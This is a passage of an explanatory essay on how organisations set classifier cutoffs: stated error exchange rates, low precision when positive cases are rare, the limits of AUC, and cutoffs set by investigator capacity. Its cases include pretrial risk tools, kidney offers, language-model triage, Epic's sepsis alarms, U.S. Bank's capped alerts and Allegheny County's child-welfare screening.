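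The survey supports the claim that jail is very harmful better than it supports any exact ratio. In *Choosing Freedom*, published in Inquest, Stevenson, Mayson, Bambauer and Roth acknowledge that people may imagine jail or crime inaccurately, and that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods. Bambauer and Roth used the same method to study prison sentences and found women much more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. A court that adopted the median answer would also overrule the half of respondents who thought crime was worse than that answer implies.

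### Two systems with a stated ratio

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. Organ procurement organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in waiting-list order, and a kidney can deteriorate while one patient after another turns it down. An organisation can skip patients on the list to place a kidney quickly, but this is unfair to those patients. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built models to identify the kidneys for which skipping patients might be worthwhile.

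The models estimate the probability that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues gave a weight of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and a weight of *β* to skipping patients unnecessarily. With these weights, a kidney should be offered out of order when its probability of early acceptance is below 1/(1 + *β*). Their main results use a *β* of 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds, and they flag a kidney when its chance of being hard to place is above one-third. This is an exchange rate of 2, because leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order counts twice as much as skipping patients unnecessarily.

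At this threshold, the most accurate model correctly flagged 3,300 of 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys of reasonable quality and wrongly flagged 1,870 of the 13,612 that patients would have accepted early. A model using only the standard kidney quality index found 485 fewer of the hard-to-place kidneys and wrongly flagged 1,111 more of the others. The ratio of 2 makes this tradeoff easy to debate. But it gives the same weight to every kidney that nobody took within 100 offers, even though some would have found a patient later and wasting a kidney is worse than delaying it.

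The second example concerns language models that advise people whether to go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released in early 2026. It recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases to the emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the cause was poor medical judgment or a badly placed threshold. They gave the same written cases to several models and asked each for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. From the two sets of answers, they estimated the exchange rate between the two errors that best fitted each model's advice.

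When the models were given no priorities, their exchange rates between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that installs a model without stating a ratio therefore accepts a ratio it has not seen. Yamin and colleagues then told the models in plain language how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and the smallest models hardly changed without reasoning.

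Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's poor result to its implicit threshold, because the models they tested ranked cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Their results only partly support this. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies than the service had, with no more unnecessary referrals. Moving a threshold along a curve cannot reduce one error without increasing the other, so something else must have improved too. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service did worse than it could have done using its supposed model's probabilities, but they could not test the service itself because that version was no longer available. The main test also had only 64 emergencies, apparently four written cases in 16 variations each. In a larger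 set with 640 emergencies, including less clear-cut ones, the AUCs were 0.88 to 0.94.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. If the benefits office's scores were half the true probabilities, a threshold of 0.4 would correspond to a true probability of 0.8. The correct exchange rate would then be 0.25, but applying the formula to 0.4 would give 1.5.

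Most of the language models in the triage study gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A ratio of 5 should give a threshold of one in six, but for a model that overstates every risk the right cutoff is higher. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital state its ratio, have clinicians review a sample of local cases, and use whichever cutoff gives the lowest total cost on that sample. The same ratio then leads to a different cutoff for each model. Elkan recommended much the same in 2001 for a type of classifier that ranks cases well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A cutoff found this way may no longer give the lowest total cost when the population changes.

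Sometimes the agency knows only a range for the probability of fraud. Suppose a missed fraud costs $800 and a wrongly held payment costs $200, so the threshold is 0.2, and the chance that a claim is fraudulent is between 5% and 45%. Charles Manski's approach is to pick the choice with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is the extra expected loss compared with the best decision for the true probability. The regret from a wrong choice equals the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two costs. If the agency pays, its regret is at most (0.45 − 0.2) × $1,000, or $250. If it holds the payment, its regret is at most (0.2 − 0.05) × $1,000, or $150, so it should hold the payment. This rule flags a case when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold.

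Pollack and colleagues handle the same difficulty by leaving some cases undecided. Two simple models each give a range for every kidney, and a model recommends an action only if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. The system refers the kidney for review if neither model recommends an action or if the two disagree. The simple models settled 93.5% of cases. This approach works only if someone has time to review the rest, and in the study a more complex model took the place of the human reviewers.

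Dominitz and Manski show that the cost formula can give the wrong threshold if the model has the wrong form. In one simulation, the two errors were equally bad, so the formula gave 0.5. With a standard but ill-fitting model, a threshold of 0.6 reduced the maximum regret from 0.31 to 0.26. They conclude that an agency should choose the model and the threshold together, though in practice one team usually builds the model and another sets the threshold later.

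### Whose costs count?

Even with perfect probabilities, the formula can produce almost any threshold, depending on whose costs go into it. Suppose checking a claim takes $50 of staff time and a typical fraud costs the benefits office $1,000. Catching a fraud saves $950, so an office that counts only its own money should check claims with at least a 5% chance of fraud. It would flag 500 of the 1,000 claims, 410 of them honest. Now suppose a held payment costs an honest claimant $450 in late rent and borrowing. If the office counts that too, a false positive costs $500, the threshold rises to about 34%, and the office flags 100 claims, 40 of them honest. Similarly, the $20 cost of a wrongly refused payment in Elkan's example is the cost to the bank, and a customer who can't pay for a train home might put it much higher.

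People who face the same decision can also have different amounts at stake. Dominitz and Manski find it curious that the breast cancer threshold does not depend on age or other illnesses. Guidance on bowel cancer screening does consider age, and advises against screening anyone over 85. In a simulation with four equally large groups, whose ideal thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, Dominitz and Manski found that the best single threshold had a maximum regret of 0.28 even with perfectly accurate probabilities. Ignoring the probabilities and choosing by each group's stakes had a maximum regret of 0.20. The groups in this example were unusually different. When the planner also knew that risk rose from one group to the next, the single threshold's maximum regret fell to 0.15. The case for separate thresholds therefore depends on how much the stakes vary.

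Some people reject any weighing of detention against prevented crime. Stevenson and Mayson begin with the objection that the state may never lock up a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime. They associate this view with the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, among others. If it is right, no number of prevented robberies can justify the detention. They reply that governments already detain people on these grounds and that the Supreme Court permits it, so they ask what the law as it stands would require. This is a response to judges who claim to be weighing liberty against safety, but it leaves Tribe's objection unanswered.

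In practice, courts following either view would release nearly everyone they now detain as dangerous. The results would differ if prediction improved. A tool that could identify with near certainty the people about to commit murder would justify detaining them on Stevenson and Mayson's reasoning, but not on the stricter view. A legislature that holds the stricter view can forbid the action outright, whatever the score. If it permits the action above some score, it has accepted an exchange rate between the two errors, even if it never states one.

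## Why can an accurate system still make so many wrong flags?

Suppose a bank screens one million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. It catches 900 frauds and misses 100, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. The bank's staff receive 10,890 flags, and about 8% of them are correct.

The system still decides about 99% of payments correctly, though one that flagged nobody would score 99.9%.

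Precision is low because fraud is rare. The next table keeps both error rates fixed and changes only the number of frauds.

| Frauds per million payments | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, since most payments are honest in every row, while the number of correct flags falls a thousandfold. On a test set with as many frauds as honest payments, the same system would have a precision of 99%, so a developer who tested it that way would not see how much precision drops when fraud is rare.

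A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth having. Staff who check the flagged payments find one fraud in every 12, against one in 1,000 if they pick at random. The bank may accept the wrong flags if a check takes a minute and the customer never notices. But if each flag freezes an account, the bank will freeze accounts over 9,990 honest payments a month.

A second test can remove many of the wrong flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the flagged payments would leave 810 frauds and 100 honest payments flagged. But two tests that rely on the same data tend to share their mistakes, so the second removes far fewer wrong flags.

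### The likelihood ratio wall

At a given prevalence, precision depends only on the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The bank's ratio is 90. The odds that a payment is fraudulent are 1 to 999 before any flag, and multiplying by 90 raises them to about 1 to 11, a precision of about 8%. *Partial VOROS* draws a minimum precision on the ROC graph, which is therefore equivalent to a minimum likelihood ratio that rises as positive cases become rarer.

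*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this limit to American pretrial risk tools. In most places, police rearrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a rate of 3%, a "high risk of violence" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach ratios of 2 to 6.

The most direct evidence comes from the public records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Violent rearrest was unusually common in these data, at 17.3%, so 47% of the flags were correct. If the rate were 3% and the likelihood ratio stayed the same, 12% of the flags would be correct, and a court would have to detain eight or nine flagged people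 to include one who would have been rearrested for violence. For other tools, Pollanen mostly infers the likelihood ratio from published AUCs, which is less certain.

Recalibration cannot solve this problem, because it keeps people in the same order and so leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. Raising the threshold can help. At the benefits office, moving it from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the likelihood ratio from 13.5 to 36, but more frauds are missed. Pollanen accepts that a very strict threshold might push precision above 50%, but expects that a tool like the Public Safety Assessment would then flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones. The "wall" therefore limits how many dangerous people a court can reliably identify with present data, but doesn't rule out high precision for a handful.

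One objection is that these base rates come from released defendants, and judges have already detained the people who seemed most dangerous. Pollanen argues that this makes the analysis conservative, but a higher true rate would lower the likelihood ratio a tool needs, which weakens the case that the requirement is out of reach. A better reply is that doubling the rate to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16. Unsolved crime could change the result more. If the true rate of violence were four times the arrest rate, or 12%, the required ratio would fall to about 7, close to the top of the range for current tools, though nobody knows their likelihood ratios for unrecorded violence.

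Heavy policing can also make a larger share of flags wrong. Many tools count past arrests and charges, and people in heavily policed areas have more of these even if they never become violent. In an invented example from Pollanen, two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, and the tool flags 62% of the violent people in each. Its false positive rate is 1.1% in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed group, so its precision is 64% in the first and 11% in the second.

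### What the AUC averages

The bank's system would have an excellent AUC (area under the ROC curve), the most common summary of how well a classifier ranks cases. If its ROC curve has the usual concave shape, a true positive rate of 90% at a false positive rate of 1% means an AUC of about 0.95 or higher. The AUC would be the same in every row of the table above, whether precision was 91% or 0.9%, because it does not depend on how common fraud is.

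Researchers disagree about whether the AUC is a good measure for rare outcomes. *Scaling Up ROC-Optimizing Support Vector Machines* (2025) recommends it because it is less sensitive than accuracy to the proportions of the two groups. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it for much the same reason, since a small false positive rate can still produce many false positives when most cases are negative. The AUC is still useful for comparing how well models rank cases in places with different base rates.

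The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Baranovski (2026) proves in *One Curve, Different Weights* that the AUC equals one half plus the average Youden index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) over every possible share of cases flagged. Flagging the top 1% counts as much as flagging the top 50%. If the bank can check at most 1% of its payments, 99% of the weight in this average falls on thresholds it will never choose.

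Baranovski illustrates the danger of choosing a model by its AUC with a lender that has ten applicants, five of whom would repay, and money for three loans. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72, but B's three highest-ranked applicants all repay, while one of A's three defaults. A's AUC is higher because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where the lender makes no loans.

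*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports the same reversal at a larger scale. It applies the error rates of two models that predict late flights to a hypothetical workload of one million cases a month, 1% of them positive.

| Cases the team can review each month | Positives caught, AUC 0.7695 | Positives caught, AUC 0.7471 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 |
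| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 |

At the tightest capacity, the model with the higher AUC catches 41 fewer positives. If a miss costs $100 and a false alarm $10, choosing that model would cost the team about $4,500 a month. At the loosest capacity, the same choice would save nearly $28,000. These sums are illustrative, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose and scored the models on the same flights and assumed that only the base rate would change. They advise applying the decision rule actually in use to fresh data and counting the results at the local base rate.

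The statistician David Hand made a different objection in 2009. When scores are calibrated, the AUC can be read as an average of a model's losses over many assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, using the best threshold for each. Hand showed that the weights come from the model's own scores. If a model gives many payments a score near 5%, much of the weight falls on the case where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while for a model with many scores near 50%, it falls on the case where the two are equally bad. Comparing these models' AUCs then means comparing averages with different weights, although the harm of a missed fraud doesn't depend on which model the bank buys. Hand proposed the H-measure, which fixes the weights in advance.

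Peter Flach and colleagues replied to Hand in 2011 that the AUC treats all models alike if the cutoff is the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs. Baranovski accepts both Hand's argument and theirs. As a measure of ranking, the AUC gives every share of flagged cases the same weight under every model, and Hand's objection applies only if we interpret the AUC as an average over costs. The ranking interpretation is mathematically consistent, but few organisations would set a cutoff by drawing a case at random.

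Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, limit the AUC to cases like that of a hospital that must ration intensive care beds but doesn't yet know how many it will have. Once the number is known, the hospital should count how many of the top-ranked patients need a bed. When each decision is independent of the others, they recommend net benefit if the threshold is known, and an average loss over a plausible range of thresholds if it is not. Researchers seldom evaluate classifiers this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences and the AUC was the most common at the one on health.

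Baranovski proposes replacing the AUC with the Youden index of the policy in use. Choosing by this index would have given the lender the right model, but like the AUC, it does not account for prevalence, so for the bank it is 0.89 in every row of the first table. When the cost ratio is known, Baranovski suggests weighting the false positive rate accordingly.

### A sepsis alarm in two versions

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, built a model to predict it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cutoff. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model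 on patients at the university's hospital.

The data covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis. At a cutoff of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so precision was 12% and sensitivity 33%. The model missed the other 1,709 cases. The alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

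Low prevalence explains only part of this result. The classifier also discriminated poorly, with an AUC of 0.63 and an implied likelihood ratio of about 1.9. With the bank's likelihood ratio of 90, precision in the same hospital would have been 86%.

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

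Other hospitals also got poor results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a precision of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

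Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version uses a more flexible type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. For each system, the researchers chose the cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

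| Health system | AUC | Prevalence | Cutoff for 60% sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's precision was 7% to 14%. But even at the best site, about three in four of the patients the new version flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the lowest false positive rate, yet a smaller share of its flags was correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Cutoffs also differed so much between sites that a hospital copying another's could end up at a very different operating point. As of August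 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Those figures count each patient's visit once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the cutoff, staff would have had to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of counting in three hospitals near Boston. Counting by hospital stay gave an AUC of 0.86 and precision of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. Counting each prediction, and checking for sepsis over the following eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62 and precision of about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals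 used the version without local training, which may be why the second AUC was lower than the one Wong and colleagues found.

### Counting at the live threshold

Published error rates can be wrong even when the AUC is right. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) recalculated the results of a benchmark for a guardrail, a classifier meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. For one version of the classifier, the published false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.50. When Xiao applied that threshold to the stored scores, the classifier flagged 23 of 1,500 negative cases, a rate of 0.015. On a million harmless messages, the published rate would mean 500,000 wrong flags, compared with about 15,000 at the recalculated rate.

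The original code estimated the false positive rate by drawing a straight line between two points on the ROC curve. This type of classifier gives only two scores, so its false positive rate jumps from 1.5% to 100%, and a point halfway along the line is close to 50%. The same method produced the published rates for all 21 versions, and 19 of the false positive rates were wrong. The mistake did not affect the AUCs.

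Pollanen recommends that anyone evaluating a court risk tool report its likelihood ratio, its precision and the number of people detained per offence prevented, all at the cutoff in use. Judges would also see a plain notice that a flag for violence is correct about one time in nine. For most organisations, monthly counts of flags, wrong flags and misses at the live threshold give the essential information. The monthly Michigan counts below are the study's totals divided evenly over its ten and a half months.

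| Per month | Bank | Michigan hospital, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 10,890 payments | About 660 stays |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | About 580 |
| Misses | 100 | About 160 |

A manager can use these counts to calculate precision and sensitivity, and to see how much work the system creates and how many people it wrongly affects. The counts need a stated unit, such as payments, patients or alerts, and a stated definition of a positive case, because both choices changed the results for sepsis.

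A hospital eventually diagnoses many of the patients its alarm missed, but a bank may hear of a missed fraud only when a customer complains, and a benefits office may never hear of one. The bank's 100 missed frauds are among 989,110 unflagged payments, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about nine times in ten. A bank that found no fraud in such a sample should report a range for its misses, because even 3,000 missed frauds a month would be consistent with that result.

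## What happens when the number of investigators sets the cutoff?

An office that has worked out its exchange rate may still lack the staff to check everyone above the threshold. Many offices never calculate one. They flag as many of the highest-scoring cases as their investigators can handle, and the score of the last case flagged becomes a capacity cutoff. Programmers call this top-*k* selection, where *k* is the number of cases flagged.

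### A staff cut changes the exchange rate

Suppose an office ranks 100,000 cases a year by calibrated score and has enough investigators for the top 2,000. The 2,000th person on the list has a 12% chance of being a true case. The next year the cases are much the same, but the office loses half its investigators, so the cutoff moves up to the 1,000th person, who has a 20% chance.

| | 2,000 investigations | 1,000 investigations |
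|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 450 | 300 |
| Other people investigated | 1,550 | 700 |
| Precision | 22.5% | 30% |
| Chance that the last person flagged is a true case | 12% | 20% |
| Implied exchange rate | 7.3 | 4 |

By the cost formula, the first cutoff implies that a miss is about seven times as bad as a needless investigation, and the second implies that it is four times as bad. Nobody at the office has reconsidered how bad either error is. The cut spared 850 people a needless investigation and left another 150 true cases undetected.

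The figure of four comes from the number of investigators, not from the office's view of how bad each error is. If its managers think a miss is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, they would like to check everyone with at least a 10% chance, but in both years they had too few staff to do so. The formula also gives the value of one more investigation. If a needless investigation counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, ignoring wages, checking one more person at 12% gains 0.12 × 9 − 0.88, or 0.2. At 20% it gains 0.20 × 9 − 0.80, or 1, so an extra investigation is worth five times as much after the staff cut as before it.

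Capacity can also push the cutoff too low. Top-*k* selection flags *k* people even if there are few true cases. If fraud fell until the 2,000th person had only a 4% chance of having committed it, a fully staffed office would still investigate that person, at an implied exchange rate of 24. An office with a stated threshold can avoid this by using the higher of that threshold and the capacity cutoff.

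### How often does capacity determine the threshold?

In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this rule experimentally. They found the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of the miss rate, the false positive rate, and the difference in true positive rates between two groups. They then found the capacity cutoff, the threshold that would flag exactly a quarter of the people, and used the higher of the two. The capacity cutoff was higher in 7,275 of 9,000 runs (80.8%). As long as it stays higher, changing the weights does not change who is flagged.

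The experiments used three public datasets (on income, reoffending and diabetes) and three common types of model, but no system in actual use. Combining these with 36 sets of weights gives only 324 different settings. Nine pairs of dataset and model with 1,000 random resamples each would make 9,000 runs, so most of the runs are probably repeated draws from the same test data.

The choice of weights also matters. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the threshold preferred without a cap flagged about 99% of people. Flagging everyone eliminates misses and makes the groups' true positive rates equal, so it scores best under a loss that puts enough weight on those two goals. A 25% cap rules out such a threshold. Capacity determined the threshold in only 32.2% of runs when the weight on misses was 0.5, compared with 98.4% when it was 2. The 80.8% figure therefore reflects the weights the researchers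 chose to test as well as the shortage of staff.

The size of the cap also matters. Capacity determined the threshold in 98.7% of runs when the system could flag 10% of people, and in 42.1% when it could flag 40%. Real caps can be much tighter. According to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026), the large Norwegian insurer Fremtind keeps its capacity secret but considers 2% to 6% of claims a realistic range to investigate. With so few investigations, almost any office that takes misses seriously will run out of staff before it reaches its preferred threshold, so whoever sets the staffing budget has more influence over the cutoff than whoever sets the exchange rate.

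### When a flag does not lead to an investigation

The example of the 1,000 investigations assumes that each flag uses exactly one investigation. In many services, a flag only prompts someone to act, and people who were never flagged may also ask for help. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* that matching the number of flags to capacity can be a mistake in such services.

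In their example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of requesting a service, which rises to 60% if the service contacts them. These people's chances of needing the service are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. Contacting the top 40 brings in 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, so it should contact 60 people instead. If it has only ten places and gives them out at random among those who ask, it does best to contact about 30.

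A service that tried to match the number of requests to those ten places would contact nobody, because ten people would ask anyway. About five of those ten would need the service, compared with about seven if it contacted the top 30. Contacting 40 would do almost as well as 30, so the exact number matters less here than whether the service contacts the people most likely to need it.

In a simulation based on sepsis alarms at eight New York hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. Part of the loss occurs because people with low scores take places from people with high scores. This is less of a problem where staff start with the highest scores, although Chan and colleagues report that their method of choosing the threshold still works well there.

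Capacity also varies over the day. Brazilian banks can hold a suspicious instant payment for up to 30 minutes in the daytime and 60 at night. If no analyst has dealt with it by then, the payment goes through. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated this system in *PixSim* and found that 52% of one fixed rule's alerts expired before an analyst resolved them. Scheduling the same number of staff hours for when alerts arrived cut this to 2%. A bank with such a backlog has a capacity limit even if no manager set one, and an alert's arrival time can determine whether an analyst resolves it. With half the team, a fixed rule lost its advantage over a rule that accounted for queue length.

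### Testing below the line

An office can find out what its cutoff misses by taking a random sample of cases from just below it and investigating them like any others. Banks call this below-the-line or below-threshold testing. If many in the sample turn out to be true cases, the cutoff is too high or the team is too small.

After its staff cut, the office with 100,000 cases might spend 100 of its 1,000 investigations on people ranked between 1,001 and 2,000. It would find about 15 true cases. To make room, it would skip the 100 lowest-ranked flagged people, among whom it would have found about 20, so it would find roughly five fewer true cases overall. In return, the office could estimate that the band contains about 150 true cases, give or take 70. The test would also subject about 85 people to a needless investigation, which is a reason to keep the sample small.

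The result gives no information about the other 98,000 people. If only 0.5% of them were true cases, there would be 490, more than three times as many as in the band. A sample taken just below the cutoff can show whether to move it a little, but not how many cases the system misses in total.

In the best-known example of such testing, the company ignored the results. American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, had software that applied 22 rules to its transactions and sent alerts to investigators. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most. As late as 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets, it employed only 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the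 investigators worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

From 2007 the bank tested samples of alerts just below its limits. In the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* says the tests regularly found that more than 25% of the transactions, and as many as 80%, should have been reported. At 50% the implied exchange rate is 1, as if failing to report a suspicious transaction were no worse than wasting one investigation, and at 80% it falls to 0.25.

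Employees asked for lower thresholds and more staff, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. Its officials had been hiding the caps from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The regulator's examiner had repeatedly warned against basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff. In 2018 the parent company accepted the prosecutors' account of the facts and agreed to pay $528 million, and the government deferred criminal charges for two years. FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer.

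The bank later re-examined six months of transactions, which produced another 24,179 alerts and 2,121 reports. About 9% of these alerts led to a report, down from 50%. The review covered more than the capped rules, but one would also expect the rate to fall when investigators look further below the cutoff. A report records a suspicion, so not all of these reports were evidence of a crime. Goldar and colleagues cite a British review that found institutions often file reports mainly to show that they are complying with the law.

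The case suggests that the manager who would have to pay for more investigators should not be able to cancel the test. U.S. Bank had a similar problem when its regulator recommended an independent validation of its software and the bank gave the work to the employee who ran the system. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue would also help, since investigators may take a case less seriously if they know it fell below the cutoff.

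### Drawing the line in Allegheny County and Rotterdam

Public agencies don't always say how they chose a cutoff. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who screen reports about children's welfare overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The county received 15,768 of these reports in 2017. By 2019 it had 23 screening positions, according to its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). State law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations. For the rest, 11,751 reports in 2017, screeners use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years.

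The tool turns this chance into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in a set of past reports, so a score of 20 means that a child's estimated risk would have been in the top 5%. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules that the county attached to the scores in the second version. If any child scored 18 or more and the household included a child of 16 or younger, the county investigated by default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to give written reasons. The top three scores cover 15% of children, but the rule covered 24% of reports, because each report takes the highest score of any child in it. Another rule recommended no investigation for the 4% of reports with low scores and only older children. Screeners had full discretion over the remaining 72%.

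Because the scores are ranks, a cutoff of 18 resembles a capacity cutoff in that it selects a share of past cases, not everyone above a chosen level of danger. Unlike a true capacity cutoff, it lets the number of flags rise when more reports arrive. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, quotes an earlier study that called the use of 5% bands "not a principled decision". Fewer than half of the children with the highest score are later removed from home, which may surprise a screener who sees "20 out of 20".

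Using the highest score in a household also affects who falls above the cutoff. The ACLU calculated that the county's rule would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) instead compared investigation rates among the highest-risk reports, and said the gap between Black and white children fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the county began using the tool. Both findings can be true because the first counts labels and the second compares how screeners treated children with similar scores.

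The department says its leaders drove the changes to these rules, with input from frontline staff and data analysis. The low-risk rule, for example, first applied to scores below 11 when every child was aged 12 or older, and later to scores up to 12 when every child was aged 7 or older. Workload was among the county's concerns, and *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) assessed whether the tool kept it reasonable. But a parent can't learn from a goal of reasonable workload how many needless investigations the county would accept to find one child in danger. The cutoff also didn't fully determine who was investigated. In an early study of the tool, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations that were supposed to be mandatory at scores of 18 or more.

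From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model trained on past investigations to rank welfare recipients by risk and select people for fraud checks. A ranking doesn't determine where the checks should stop. Unless the city also decides what level of risk justifies a check, the number of checks it can carry out sets the cutoff.

### The case for a capacity cutoff

An alert is useful only if someone reviews it. In June 2013 U.S. Bank's software raised alerts on the wire transfers of more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Lifting the caps without hiring more investigators would have increased the number of unreviewed alerts.

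Ranking also directs an office's limited investigations to the cases most likely to need them. Before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports, only 1% of which led to a child's removal within two years. They closed one in four of the highest-risk reports without investigation. Top-*k* selection is also less sensitive to poor calibration than a fixed threshold, because the list depends only on the order of the scores.

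A shortage of investigators can also protect people. An office that can carry out only 1,000 investigations cannot wrongly investigate more than 1,000 people, however bad its model is. An agency that sends out automated debt notices has no such limit. A legislature that distrusts the model, or dislikes how intrusive investigations are, might reasonably keep the team small.

This protection does not reach everyone equally. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two ways of sharing out a scarce public service: serving groups strictly in order of priority, and giving every group a fixed share. They use figures on homeless people in a large North American city. Suppose the city can house 5% of them and puts families before single adults. Refugees are more likely to be in families, so 5.5% of refugees get housing, compared with 4.4% of other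 people. The gap is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance is 26% higher. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% would cut that relative difference to 13%.

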